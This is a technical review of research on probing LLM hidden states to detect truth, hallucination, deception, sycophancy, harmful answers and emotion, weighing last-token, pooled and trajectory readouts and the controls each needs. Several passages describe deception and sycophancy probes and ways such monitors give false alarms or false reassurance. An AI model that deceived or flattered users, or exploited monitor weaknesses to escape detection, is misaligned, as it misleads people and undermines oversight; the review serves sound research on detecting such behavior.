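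Snel and Oh did not probe hidden states, so their result doesn't rule out a persistent internal sign of the error. For example, the hidden state at "Edison" might retain a trace of the earlier uncertainty. But the output scores for "Thomas" come from the top-layer hidden state one position earlier, so the entropy signal shows that at least this state reflects the uncertainty. Even there, the signal was unreliable, and its strength varied greatly between responses.

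### The last-token assumption

Many probes for truth are trained on complete statements and read the last token, usually the period. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that this relies on a flawed assumption, because a model may not carry a signal from the decisive word to the period. They argue that the probe itself should identify the informative tokens.

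The first six words of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" make no claim that could be true or false. They also begin "The city of Riga is in Ecuador", so a probe has to score them identically in both sentences. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied existing last-token probes to such early words and found that the probes confidently classified tokens like "the", "city" and "of" as true or false. A probe that works at the period can therefore give meaningless results elsewhere, which would cause false alarms or false reassurance in a monitor that reads arbitrary tokens.

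The sAwMIL method treats a statement as a bag of tokens with one label for the whole bag. A linear classifier first learns which tokens best separate the labels. The method then marks the highest-scoring tokens as positive if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "Riga is in Latvia", and trains a final classifier on individual tokens. Separate classifiers detect true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, such as a claim about an invented city.

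The method assumes that only a few tokens carry the signal, so its success can't show that the other tokens lack it. The false verdicts at early words are more direct evidence against using the same readout at every token.

### Truth or recall

Probes for correctness may detect whether the model has recalled an answer it learned rather than whether its statement is true. Recall and truth usually coincide on trivia questions, but a model that has learned a common misconception may recall "Thomas Edison" as easily as a correct name. A probe for successful recall would then classify the wrong answer as correct. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, the labels come from human knowledge, and the model may have learned something different or nothing at all.

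Luo and colleagues provide the closest evidence on this. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by blocking attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They called a case question-anchored if this flipped the probe's classification of the answer, and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking randomly chosen question words had much less effect.

The question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about better-known subjects. This fits the recall explanation, because the probe's prediction depended on the question mainly when the model was likely to know the fact. For obscure subjects, the prediction hardly changed even when the model received only the answer. In those cases, the probe may be using the wording of the answer, which doesn't reveal the question.

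The researchers found similar trends at the final token, at the last exact answer token and at the token just before the exact answer. The last position complicates their account because, in a response that begins "It is Columbia", the hidden state at "is" is computed without "Columbia" as input. The probe's verdict there can't come from reading the answer. If that verdict stays the same under the blocking, it may be the probe's default or a prediction from the rest of the question. Similar trends at the three positions therefore don't establish that the same signal is present at all of them.

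*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts world events from news articles. The model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 percent of the time otherwise. Probes read at the end of the prompt already predicted whether the model would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The researchers' final probe, read late in the response, scored 0.756.

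The similar scores don't necessarily support reading at any position. A probe could reach them just by detecting whether the prompt contains a likely answer, which is another way of telling easy questions from hard ones.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

For deception, unlike factual correctness, the decisive information may be in the prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares reading methods for deception and two other behaviors, and describes the earlier work it builds on.

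In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe on pairs of responses from Llama 3.3 70B. Both responses in a pair stated the same fact, but the system prompt told the model to be honest in one and to deceive in the other. The researchers scored each response by averaging the probe's scores over all its tokens. On a test in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie, the probe's AUROC was 0.964. Because each response's score is an average, this result does not show how many of the tokens carried the signal.

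In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways of pooling across tokens in probes that detect whether a conversation has high stakes, such as one in which a user asks for investment advice. Learned attention weights, a softmax weighting and a plain mean worked best, while a probe at the last token consistently did poorly. They explained that the stakes often depend on every token of a conversation. But the last token can attend to all of them, so this explanation works only if attention leaves much of the evidence at earlier tokens instead of gathering it at the last one.

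Bajwa and Poesio compared these methods on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each behavior, they tested probes that either read the last token, averaged over tokens, or weighted tokens by learned attention. They trained linear probes with logistic regression and also tried a simpler method, taking the difference between the two classes' average hidden states.

The high-stakes probes were trained on invented prompts and tested on real conversations. Averaging gave an AUROC of 0.77 with logistic regression and 0.74 with the difference of means, and learned attention gave 0.76. Both last-token probes scored 0.69. This ranking agrees with that of McKenzie and colleagues.

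The ranking of the probes reversed for sycophancy. In these texts, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model either agrees or gives the right country. The replies follow a template, so a sycophantic reply and a candid one differ mainly in the last word. The best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on a new topic, arithmetic. The two averaging probes did worst because the template diluted the signal from the last word. Learned attention did almost as well as last-token reading. In one example, it put 38 percent of its weight on the word that repeated the professor's claim.

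A probe that only detected agreement with the professor could have done almost as well. In the training data, 29 percent of the candid replies also agreed with the professor, because the professor was right. Such a probe would rank sycophantic replies above the 71 percent of candid replies that disagreed and give the other 29 percent the same score as the sycophantic ones, which yields an AUROC of 0.855. Bajwa and Poesio did not test for this shortcut, but they list it as a limitation. If the arithmetic test had a similar mix, most of its best score of 0.88 could come from detecting agreement.

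One deception test used the same question and answer, word for word, in the honest and deceptive versions, and changed only the situation in the system prompt. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95, including one that read only the last token. This is good evidence that attention can bring the context into a response token, because the words of the response could not have revealed the label. However, the test had only 27 pairs, and a probe might succeed by recognizing the kind of system prompt rather than an intention to deceive.

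On the role-playing test, where the honest and deceptive answers had different wording, the best probe scored only 0.71. With both tests combined, averaging with logistic regression reached 0.72. At the last token, logistic regression scored 0.57 and the difference of means scored 0.70. Changing the type of probe at the last token therefore made a larger difference (0.13) than switching from the best last-token probe to the best averaging probe (0.02).

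Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap between their scores and the earlier ones mainly to model size. That is plausible for deception, but less so for high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio scored 0.76 with learned attention on the real conversations, while McKenzie and colleagues reached about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model. But when McKenzie and colleagues compared model sizes, the score rose only from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion. Other differences, such as the amount of training data or the layer, probably contributed.

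### The disagreement over pooling

Sarfati and colleagues write that pooling across a text "recovers signal that no single position retains." They acknowledge that each hidden state contains earlier context, but argue that the model compresses and filters it. They trained probes on the mean of the hidden states, on learned attention weights, and on the covariance of the hidden states, which measures how their entries vary together across tokens.

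Their experiment on mathematics nevertheless used a single token. They read the hidden state just before the final answer and predicted whether that answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.894 for the original Qwen3-8B and 0.929 for a version they had trained to state its confidence more accurately. The best alternative, which used token probabilities across the whole response, reached 0.752 and 0.865 for the same two models. So the hidden state at one well-chosen token can be a strong predictor of correctness, even after a long chain of reasoning.

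The results in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also favor the last token. Sadeghi and Becker probed for the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews in three models from different families. For both properties in all three models, the score at the last token separated the labels better than the maximum score over all tokens. But a maximum can fail because one irrelevant token happens to score high, so this result doesn't show that the last token would also match a mean.

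These studies disagree less than they seem to, since they use different tasks, training methods and comparisons.

| Study | Property | Layer | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Correctness of short answers | Middle, chosen for each dataset | MLP, trained anew at each position | End of first sentence beats last token |
| Bajwa and Poesio | High stakes | 20 of 32 | Linear | Mean and learned attention beat last token |
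| Bajwa and Poesio | Sycophancy | 19 of 32 | Linear | Last token beats mean |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truth, sentiment | 14 of 32 or 21 of 48 | Linear, by formula | Last token beats maximum |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Correctness in mathematics | 18 or 21 of 36 | Linear | Last token before the answer beats output probabilities |

Most of the differences come from where the evidence appears in the text. A high-stakes prompt describes a whole situation, and averaging combines evidence from all its tokens (a median of 58 in the training set), whereas the evidence in a sycophantic reply is in one word near the end. The causal mask also weakens averaging, because activations at early tokens contain no information from later text. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging did worse than using the last token for this reason.

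None of these probes works best near the last layer of its model. Bajwa and Poesio's probe for deception reads layer 12 of 32, and Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probes did best in layers 19 to 24 of 36. This agrees with evidence from interventions that the last layers mainly help predict the next word. It also means high AUROCs in these studies are not evidence for the late layers in particular.

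The choice of layer can also favor one way of reading the hidden states. Bajwa and Poesio picked each detection layer by how well a probe on averaged hidden states performed there, so it may not have been the best layer for their last-token probes. A fair comparison would choose the layer separately for each position, using data outside the final test set.

Many researchers choose a token position to suit the task. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) read the last prompt token to predict the right option in multiple-choice questions. They averaged over the whole response to detect unsafe content, and over the first 128 tokens to forecast whether a mathematical solution would be correct. Each choice is reasonable, but high scores on all three tasks would not mean that the positions are interchangeable.

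### Why a good pooled score can mislead

A simple calculation shows how little a pooled score reveals about individual tokens. Suppose a probe gives each token a score with normally distributed noise, and the average scores of the two classes are $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUROC for one token is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one imaginary model, all 100 tokens of a response have a separation of 0.5. Each token alone gives an AUROC of 0.64.

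Averaging reduces the noise, but less so if the noise at different tokens is correlated. With $n$ tokens and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

For 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.33. The averages are therefore about 1.5 standard deviations apart (0.5 divided by 0.33), and the AUROC rises to 0.86.

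In another imaginary model, five tokens have a separation of 3, the other 95 have none, and the noise is independent. The five strong tokens raise the average by 0.15. The standard deviation of the average is 0.1, so the averages are again 1.5 standard deviations apart. The AUROC after averaging is again 0.86, but the individual tokens are very different.

| AUROC | Weak signal at all 100 tokens | Strong signal at five tokens |
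|---|---|---|
| One random token | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| The best token | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Mean of 100 tokens | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Maximum of 100 tokens | about 0.76 | about 0.98 |

A study that reported only the mean could not distinguish these models. In the model with five strong tokens, a monitor that read one random token would perform barely better than chance. Success with pooled tokens therefore does not show that a probe would work on an arbitrary token.

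The other rows suggest ways to tell whether a few tokens carry a strong signal or all of them carry a weak one. The maximum does better than the mean in the first case and worse in the second. Response length can also help distinguish them. If the response doubles to 200 tokens but still has only five strong ones, the AUROC of the mean falls to 0.77, whereas a weak signal at every token would keep it at 0.86. The mean also discards the order of the scores, which classifiers that use a whole path can exploit.

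The model with the weak signal encodes the state persistently, but a probe reading a single token would still rank a random pair of responses wrongly 36 percent of the time. Reading the state from any token requires the signal to be strong as well as persistent.

### Controls for a claim about any token

A study can use five controls to test the claim that a probe works at any token: random positions, unseen positions, a text-only classifier, matched wording and transfer to new data.

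To control for the choice of position, researchers should draw one token at random from each response and score it without pooling. They should also report results by position and by kind of token, because an average of 0.75 over all positions could mean 0.75 at every position, or 1.0 at half of them and 0.5 at the rest.

High scores at random positions do not show that a state is persistently encoded if the probe was trained on every kind of position, because a flexible probe could learn one rule for commas and another for nouns. Researchers can test for this by training the probe on the first 50 tokens and applying it, unchanged, to later ones, or by training it on words and testing it on punctuation. A state can be decodable at both words and punctuation without being persistently encoded. For example, it might shift the hidden states in one direction at words and in the opposite direction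 at punctuation. Separate probes might then each reach an AUROC of 0.9, but the probe trained on words would score 0.1 at punctuation.

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier tests whether the hidden states predict the label better than the text alone. The classifier should receive the same text the model had processed up to the chosen token, including the prompt. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may still be useful for monitoring, but its accuracy is weak evidence of an internal state. Sycophancy and emotion probes need this control because the wording of a reply can reveal the label.

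Matched wording removes such clues from the response. Researchers can have the model process the same answer after an honest and a deceptive instruction, as in the test by Bajwa and Poesio. A classifier given only the answer must then score 0.5. The prompts still differ, so a good comparison would also include a prompt that discusses deception without asking for it. A deception probe should not react to that prompt just because it contains the word "deceive".

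Probes often do worst on new kinds of data. The AUROC of Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high stakes fell by 0.20 to 0.28 between invented prompts and real conversations. Their best probe for deception fell from a perfect score on held-out training pairs to 0.71 on role-playing. They also cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for truth failed even on negated statements. Researchers should therefore test probes on data that differs in subject, wording and form of response. They should again score single tokens at random positions, because five strong tokens could account for a pooled score on the new data too.

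## Classifiers of token trajectories

A probe classifies one hidden state, or a pool of them, without information about how it formed. A trajectory classifier takes an ordered series of hidden states or probe scores, so it might detect a response-level state at a token even when no single layer shows it.

The input to these classifiers determines whether they support reading response-level states from any token. Some classifiers follow one token through the layers, and others follow a score along the text. The most direct test on ordinary words follows a single word as the sentence around it grows.

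### One token through all the layers

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that classifies a response using one token's hidden states from every layer. It uses the last token of the response, at the point where the model is about to produce its end marker. A learned map reduces each layer's hidden state to 128 numbers. A small transformer then attends over the sequence of reduced states, and a linear classifier labels the response as hallucinated or not. The method uses no other position, so it doesn't test whether a randomly chosen token would work.

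The researchers tested the method on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and one of reasoning questions. Compared with a linear probe on the last layer alone, it raised the average AUROC by 0.001 (Vicuna 7B) to 0.025 (Gemma 2B). The last layer is also a weak baseline, since probes usually do better on middle layers.

For a fairer comparison, Suresh and colleagues tested the method against the best single layer, chosen on the training domain. They used 20 pairs of datasets, training on one and testing on the other. The method's AUROC was 1.3 to 3.6 percent higher than the single layer's for four of the models and 1.6 percent lower for Llama 3.1 8B.

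They also tried simpler ways of combining the layers of Llama 7B. A linear classifier on the concatenated hidden states of all layers got an AUROC of 0.831 on TriviaQA, slightly above the 0.820 of their own method. Taking the maximum of each entry across layers gave only 0.774. Knowing which layer each value came from therefore helps, but there is little sign that the trajectory across layers adds much more. When they trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions about cities, every design scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

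An earlier method, Chain-of-Embedding (2024), also follows a path through the layers, but it first averages the hidden states of all the response's tokens at each layer, so the path describes the whole response rather than any particular token.

### The words at both ends of the path

A depth trajectory has its own source of false success. It starts at the embedding of the current word and ends at the vector from which the model predicts the next one. The changes that the layers make have to add up to the difference between these two ends:

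$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1}\right) = h_t^{L} - h_t^{0}.$$

The current word determines $h_t^0$, apart from any position information in the embedding. The vector $h_t^L$ has to give likely next words high scores, though the next word doesn't determine it completely. In the models that Csordás and colleagues examined, the second half of the layers mainly refined those scores. A good part of a token's path therefore depends on the current word and the next one.

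Suppose one response is "It is Columbia." and another is "It is Charleston, a port city." The paths at the two city names start from different embeddings and lead towards different next tokens, a period and a comma. A classifier could tell the paths apart by the length or direction of their steps even if the model had no internal sign that Charleston is the wrong answer.

Cross-Layer Attention Probing avoids half of this problem because it is applied where the next token is always the end marker. A detector applied at arbitrary tokens would not have this advantage. Researchers could test for the problem by comparing correct and incorrect responses only at positions that share the same current word and most likely next word. If the paths still differed between their endpoints, those words could not explain the difference.

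### A grid of layers and tokens

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) gave their classifiers hidden states from all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and up to 96 generation steps at once. The model answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage could not answer. At each step, they saved the newest token's hidden state from every layer, padding shorter answers with zeros and truncating longer ones. They labeled each answer using a second language model's judgment of whether the passage supported it.

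The resulting grid has 3,072 cells, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained five probe designs on it and tested them on 5,000 further answers.

| How the probe uses the grid | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Averages all layers and tokens | 0.744 |
| Averages the tokens, but treats each layer separately | 0.807 |
| Attends across layers at each token, then across tokens | 0.829 |
| Attends to all cells at once | 0.849 |
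| Attends across tokens within each layer, then across layers | 0.858 |

Designs that preserved more of the grid's structure had better detection. However, the designs also differ in size and flexibility, so the table doesn't isolate the value of the path. The three designs with attention can put most of their weight on a few cells, so their success is little evidence about whether the other cells matter. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not report a test using only one token's column of the grid, whether random or chosen.

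Another problem is that the padding can reveal the answer's length. If the average in the simplest design includes the empty cells, a ten-token answer will have an average about a tenth as large as that of a 96-token answer with similar hidden states. Length may well predict the label here, because the right response to a passage that doesn't contain the answer is to say so, and such replies tend to have stock wording.

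The study's simple baselines scored each answer by its similarity to the reference answers. Their AUROCs were 0.41 to 0.42, which would become 0.58 to 0.59 if the scores were reversed. The internal probes did much better, but the obvious comparison would be a classifier trained only on the answer's length or text, which could use length or stock wording in ways a similarity score can't.

### A score that follows the reasoning

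A sequence trajectory can show when a signal appears. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) covers seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and uses hidden states from the prompt and the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer will be harmful. Reading only the text of the reasoning is risky because its harmfulness didn't match the answer's in 3 to 12 percent of cases.

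Their probe uses hidden states from several layers of the model. In each layer, a small network transforms the token's hidden state into a new vector, and the probe keeps the largest value each entry has reached so far. A linear readout turns these running maxima into a score, and a final step combines the layers' scores into one probability. Repeating this at every token produces the trajectory.

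A simplified example has two entries, a single layer and a readout that subtracts the second entry from the first.

| Token | Transformed state | Running maximum | Score from this token alone | Score from the running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.8) | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.0, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.1 |

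The score can fall even though the maxima never do, because the second entry counts against the first. At token 4, the score comes entirely from the hidden states of tokens 2 and 3. Having a value at every token does not mean that every token carries the signal, because pooling happens before the trajectory is computed.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also plotted the trajectory without pooling, which is the closest they came to reading arbitrary tokens. The probability changed by 0.26 on average between consecutive tokens and swung between extremes throughout the chain of thought. A persistently encoded state should give a much steadier reading, although a probe trained on last tokens may work badly on other tokens.

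Last-token probes predicted harmful answers with an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for maximum pooling and 0.913 for the mean. They did worst in all 28 combinations of model and training data, but the size of the gap depended on the training data. Probes trained on the models' own chains of thought averaged 0.855 at the last token and 0.960 with maximum pooling. For probes trained on texts inserted into a fixed template, the gap was twice as large, with 0.705 against 0.921. A probe trained on the last token of a template probably transfers poorly to the last token of a chain of thought, whereas a maximum over the whole text depends less on where the text ends.

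To test whether the path adds anything, the researchers trained a second classifier on features such as the path's trend, peaks and final value. They compared this with a static probe, whose single score is the maximum over the whole text. In the 34 of 112 comparisons where the static probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the path features raised it every time, by an average of 0.217. On the test set that matched the training data, the static probe was already strong for the five Llama and Qwen models, and the path features added only 0.005 to 0.020.

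Some of the large gains are possible without information about the shape of the path. On one dataset, the static probe for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.307, so it usually ranked harmful and harmless cases in the wrong order. A second classifier trained on labels from that dataset could reach 0.693 by reversing the score, but it reached 0.933. A classifier trained on a different dataset, where the static score was not reversed, still reached 0.802, so reversal can't be the whole explanation.

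The most useful features for harmfulness were the final value of the path and its ratio to the maximum. The score's final level was mainly what mattered, and a probe could read that at the end without following the path. A single maximum over the whole text does worse, probably because it includes the prompt, and a harmful request may produce a high score even if the model is about to refuse.

Results in mathematics were more mixed. When the researchers held out one category of problem at a time, the path features raised the AUROC for predicting wrong answers by an average of 0.063. When they trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, the features brought no improvement for the five Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were close to their best performance after only 5 percent of the chain of thought. Few calculations will have gone wrong by then, so the path probably reflects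 how difficult the problem is for the model.

Across the seven models, the gain from the path was larger when the static probe scored lower, with correlations between gain and static score of −0.93 and −0.89 on the two mathematics datasets. This is partly because the gain is defined as the path classifier's score minus the static probe's score. If the path classifier had the same score for every model, such as 0.75, the correlation would be exactly −1.

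### Responses that fork

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, studied how correct and hallucinated responses diverge by comparing responses to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts couldn't explain the divergence. Akarlar sampled 20 responses to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated responses. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, for example, it sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon", the former capital.

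Akarlar compares paths directly instead of training a classifier on them, covering every layer for the newest token at each step. Before the first token, all responses to a prompt share the same hidden states because of the causal mask. In 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed this way, the model's predictions in the correct and hallucinated runs differed clearly as soon as the first token was added. By the fifth step, the average hidden states of the two groups were more than 50 standard deviations apart in every layer.

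After the fork, the hidden states belong to different words, since one run is processing "Naypyidaw" and the other "Yangon". The gap between them may therefore not be the very strong internal signal of hallucination it looks like. Runs that begin with the same words also have almost identical hidden states, so the standard deviation is tiny and the gap, measured in standard deviations, is huge. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input to all later steps, so his method measures the effects of the fork, not its cause.

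A useful control would be to compare correct responses that are worded differently, such as one that begins with "Naypyidaw" and another that begins with "the planned city of Naypyidaw". If their paths separated just as quickly, the separation would reflect wording rather than truth.

Akarlar also patched hidden states between correct and hallucinated runs. A state from a hallucinated run made correct runs hallucinate in up to 87.5 percent of trials, depending on the layer, while a state from a correct run fixed hallucinated runs in at most 33.3 percent. He concludes that a model can easily start hallucinating but has trouble recovering.

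Without any patch, new runs on these prompts were correct only 10.4 percent of the time, which is the right baseline for the repairs. The 87.5 percent figure needs a different baseline, the rate at which correct runs fail when restarted at the same token without a patch. That rate might be high, since the other 89.6 percent of new runs were either hallucinated or unclassifiable. The highest figures are also likely to be somewhat too high, because they were selected from 28 layers with 24 trials each.

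The shared starting state also held some information. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78. Within categories of prompt, the correlation mostly vanished, falling to −0.05 for questions about invented things and −0.20 for sentences with a false premise. It was positive only for factual questions, at 0.45, and with 14 prompts this could be chance. The probe had mainly learned to recognize the kind of question. That information was already present at the last prompt token, so it can't be attributed to the trajectory that followed.

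### One word in a growing sentence

*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (Storer and Zimmerman, 2026) comes closest to testing an arbitrary token. It follows a single word in garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation and then force them to revise it. In "The committee mentioned the issue would cause a problem at the meeting," readers first take "the issue" as the thing the committee mentioned, until "would" shows that it begins a new clause. Adding "that" after "mentioned" removes the ambiguity.

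The ambiguity belongs to the sentence, so the question is whether a single word's hidden states reveal it. Storer and Zimmerman used RoBERTa, a two-way model from the BERT family. They gave it the first word of a sentence, then the first two words, then the first three, and so on to the end. Each time, they saved the final hidden state of the same token. If $\phi(t, n)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ when the model has received $n$ words, each step of the path is

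$$D_n = \phi(t, n) - \phi(t, n-1).$$

This trajectory stays at one layer and one token while only the context changes, unlike a depth trajectory or a sequence trajectory. Keeping the word the same at every step removes word identity, one of the usual confounds.

The researchers then trained a small convolutional network, which detects patterns across neighboring steps, to classify whether a path came from a garden-path sentence or from its unambiguous counterpart. They trained it on 80 percent of one collection of sentences from psycholinguistics, validated it on the rest, and tested it on a second collection with much longer sentences. They repeated this with 100 random starting points.

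They first trained the classifier on the path of the special token that RoBERTa places at the start of every text, which often serves as a summary of the whole input. They then retrained it on the paths of ordinary words.

| Token whose path the classifier receives | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Special start token | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| First word of the sentence | 97.8% | 99.7% |
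| First word of the ambiguous part | 94.8% | 54.9% |
| Next-to-last word | 59% | 51% |

Using the first word instead of the special token lowered performance by 0.7 percentage points on the first collection and 0.1 on the second. The first word is often just "The", and RoBERTa is not trained to summarize a sentence there, so the result is good evidence that attention can bring sentence-level information to an ordinary word. Storer and Zimmerman conclude that such information is not confined to tokens reserved for it.

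The other two rows don't support reading from any token. Classification from the first word of the ambiguous part worked well on familiar sentences but was little better than guessing on the second collection. Storer and Zimmerman suspect that the difference in sentence length caused the drop, because this word's path begins partway through the sentence.

The poor result for the next-to-last word has a simpler explanation. Its path has only one step, computed by subtracting the word's hidden state before the last word arrives from its hidden state afterward. This removes whatever the two states have in common. If the earlier state already reflected the ambiguity, the subtraction could remove most of that signal. The 59 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a probe could read from the hidden state itself. For this word, the researchers also used a different kind of network and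 reported its best accuracy rather than an average.

Even the classifier for the first word uses a path built from several hidden states. For the 12-word example sentence, the path has 11 steps of 768 numbers each, from 12 separate runs of the model. The researchers did not report how well a classifier would do with only the first word's final hidden state, which is the version that would be useful for monitoring. They also did not draw a word at random from each sentence.

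### What the path may reveal besides ambiguity

The unambiguous sentences commonly contain the word "that", so a classifier could identify them by this word without detecting ambiguity. The two versions of the example have the same first three words, but the fourth is "the" in one and "that" in the other. The first word's hidden state shifts in response to the fourth word, and a classifier could learn to recognize the shift caused by "that". The near-perfect accuracy on the second collection fits this explanation, because a cue as simple as one word would carry over easily to new sentences.

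Storer and Zimmerman tried to rule out the possibility that the classifier was only detecting the word "that" by shuffling the steps of the special token's path. They reasoned that shuffling would remove a characteristic turn but leave "that" detectable. Accuracy after retraining fell to 56 percent, so the order of the steps mattered. But the classifier may still have relied on "that". The word tends to appear at a similar place in these sentences, and a network trained on a small collection may fail to find its step once shuffling moves it to a random place. Storer and Zimmerman say that they haven't shown definitively which feature the classifier uses.

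A better test would use sentences in which "that" makes no difference to the meaning. "The committee said she would cause a problem" is not a garden-path sentence, because "she" can't be the object of "said", and adding "that" after "said" changes almost nothing. If the classifier also separated these two versions, it would be detecting the word "that". If it treated both as unambiguous, there would be much stronger evidence that it detects ambiguity.

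Adding "that" also lengthens the sentence by one word and the path by one step. This may affect another part of the study, which compared the paths of all the words in the sentences. One measure was the total distance that a word's hidden state travels. Another was the distance from the path's start to its end divided by this total, so that a straight path scores 1 and a winding one scores less. Neither differed significantly between the two kinds of sentence. A significant difference (p = 0.021) appeared only when the researchers multiplied the ratio by the number of steps, which tends to be higher in the sentences with "that".

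That difference was small in any case, with a maximum gap of 0.127 between the two cumulative distributions. If both kinds of word were equally common, the best cutoff on this measure would classify about 56 percent of them correctly. This is the closest the study comes to picking a word at random, although a single number per word uses far less information than the full path.

Hidden states also move when the added text has no meaning. Storer and Zimmerman placed the word "bank" in a context of random tokens and kept adding more. In RoBERTa, the word's hidden state kept shifting, by an amount that appeared to grow with the length of the context. DeBERTa, a related model that stores position separately from content, showed no obvious relationship between shift and length. Part of a word's path in RoBERTa may therefore reflect only the length of the context.

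The tokens also differed in what their paths reflected. In sentences containing "run", the hidden states of the special token grouped mainly by sentence type, such as question or command. Those of "run" grouped more by the word's meaning, such as running a program or running for office, but this grouping appeared only in the third and fourth most important directions of variation. An ordinary word may therefore hold information about the sentence in a different form or strength from its neighbors, in which case one fixed readout would not work on all of them.

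### Why the first word cannot do this in a text generator

The best result in the study depends on two-way attention. Under a causal mask, later words can't change the first word's hidden state, so every step $D_n$ would be zero, apart from rounding errors, and the path would be a single point. The two versions of the example share their first three words, so a classifier reading the hidden state of any of those words in a text generator would be right exactly half the time.

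In a text generator, only words from the point of difference onward could reveal the ambiguity, so the 99.7 percent result for the first word could not be reproduced in a chatbot. The RoBERTa classifiers failed at those later positions on the second collection, but both tests had problems, so the failure isn't evidence that text generators lack the information there.

Storer and Zimmerman repeated some of their comparisons with other models. DeBERTa and DistilBERT gave curves similar to RoBERTa's, but they also attend in both directions. The researchers then used OLMo, a text generator, to measure how similar an ambiguous word's hidden state is in the two versions of a sentence as more words arrive. They report that the similarity dips and then recovers, as in RoBERTa, though at different points in the sentence.

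With a causal mask, this similarity can't change for a given pair of sentences once the model has processed the word in both. The average must therefore move for another reason, perhaps because sentences of different lengths enter and leave it at different steps. So the OLMo curve is not evidence that later context changes the word's hidden state.

One could adapt the experiment to text generators by adding the same extra token, such as a colon, after the first word, then after the first two words, and so on, and reading the hidden state at that token each time. The token would be the same at every step and could attend to everything before it. But because it is not part of the sentence, a path that revealed the ambiguity would show only that the model can retrieve the information at that point, not that any of the sentence's own words hold it.

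## Direct searches for a state that persists across tokens

Researchers can also search for a persistent state directly, by training one detector to work at every token a speaker produces, regardless of its content. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried this with emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotion is a natural test case because human moods outlast single sentences. The researchers note that a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful line. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and use "emotion" to mean an internal representation of an emotion concept that affects what the model writes.

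### How the researchers made the emotion vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, with instructions never to use the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

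$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'} .$$

The subtraction removes what the stories for all emotions have in common. The researchers also removed the directions in which hidden states vary most during emotionally neutral conversations. They measured an emotion at a token by projecting the token's hidden state onto the vector, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

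The averaging gives equal weight to every token from the 50th onward, but a few tokens with strong readings could supply most of the result. Although the original stories were written to convey a single emotion throughout, the vectors' readings on them were highest at the words that expressed or implied the emotion and varied across the rest.

### Emotion carried into identical words

One experiment tested whether emotional context affects the hidden states of later words that have no emotional content of their own. A user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the anniversary party they are throwing. The description is the same in both versions, so any difference in its hidden states must have come through attention.

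In early layers, the reading of the "happy" vector differed mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, it also differed at the identical words that followed. This difference was largest at "throwing" and stayed small through the rest of the description. A second experiment changed only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In late layers, the "terrified" vector gave higher readings for the dangerous dose, although the user claimed to feel great. The reading therefore reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's stated mood.

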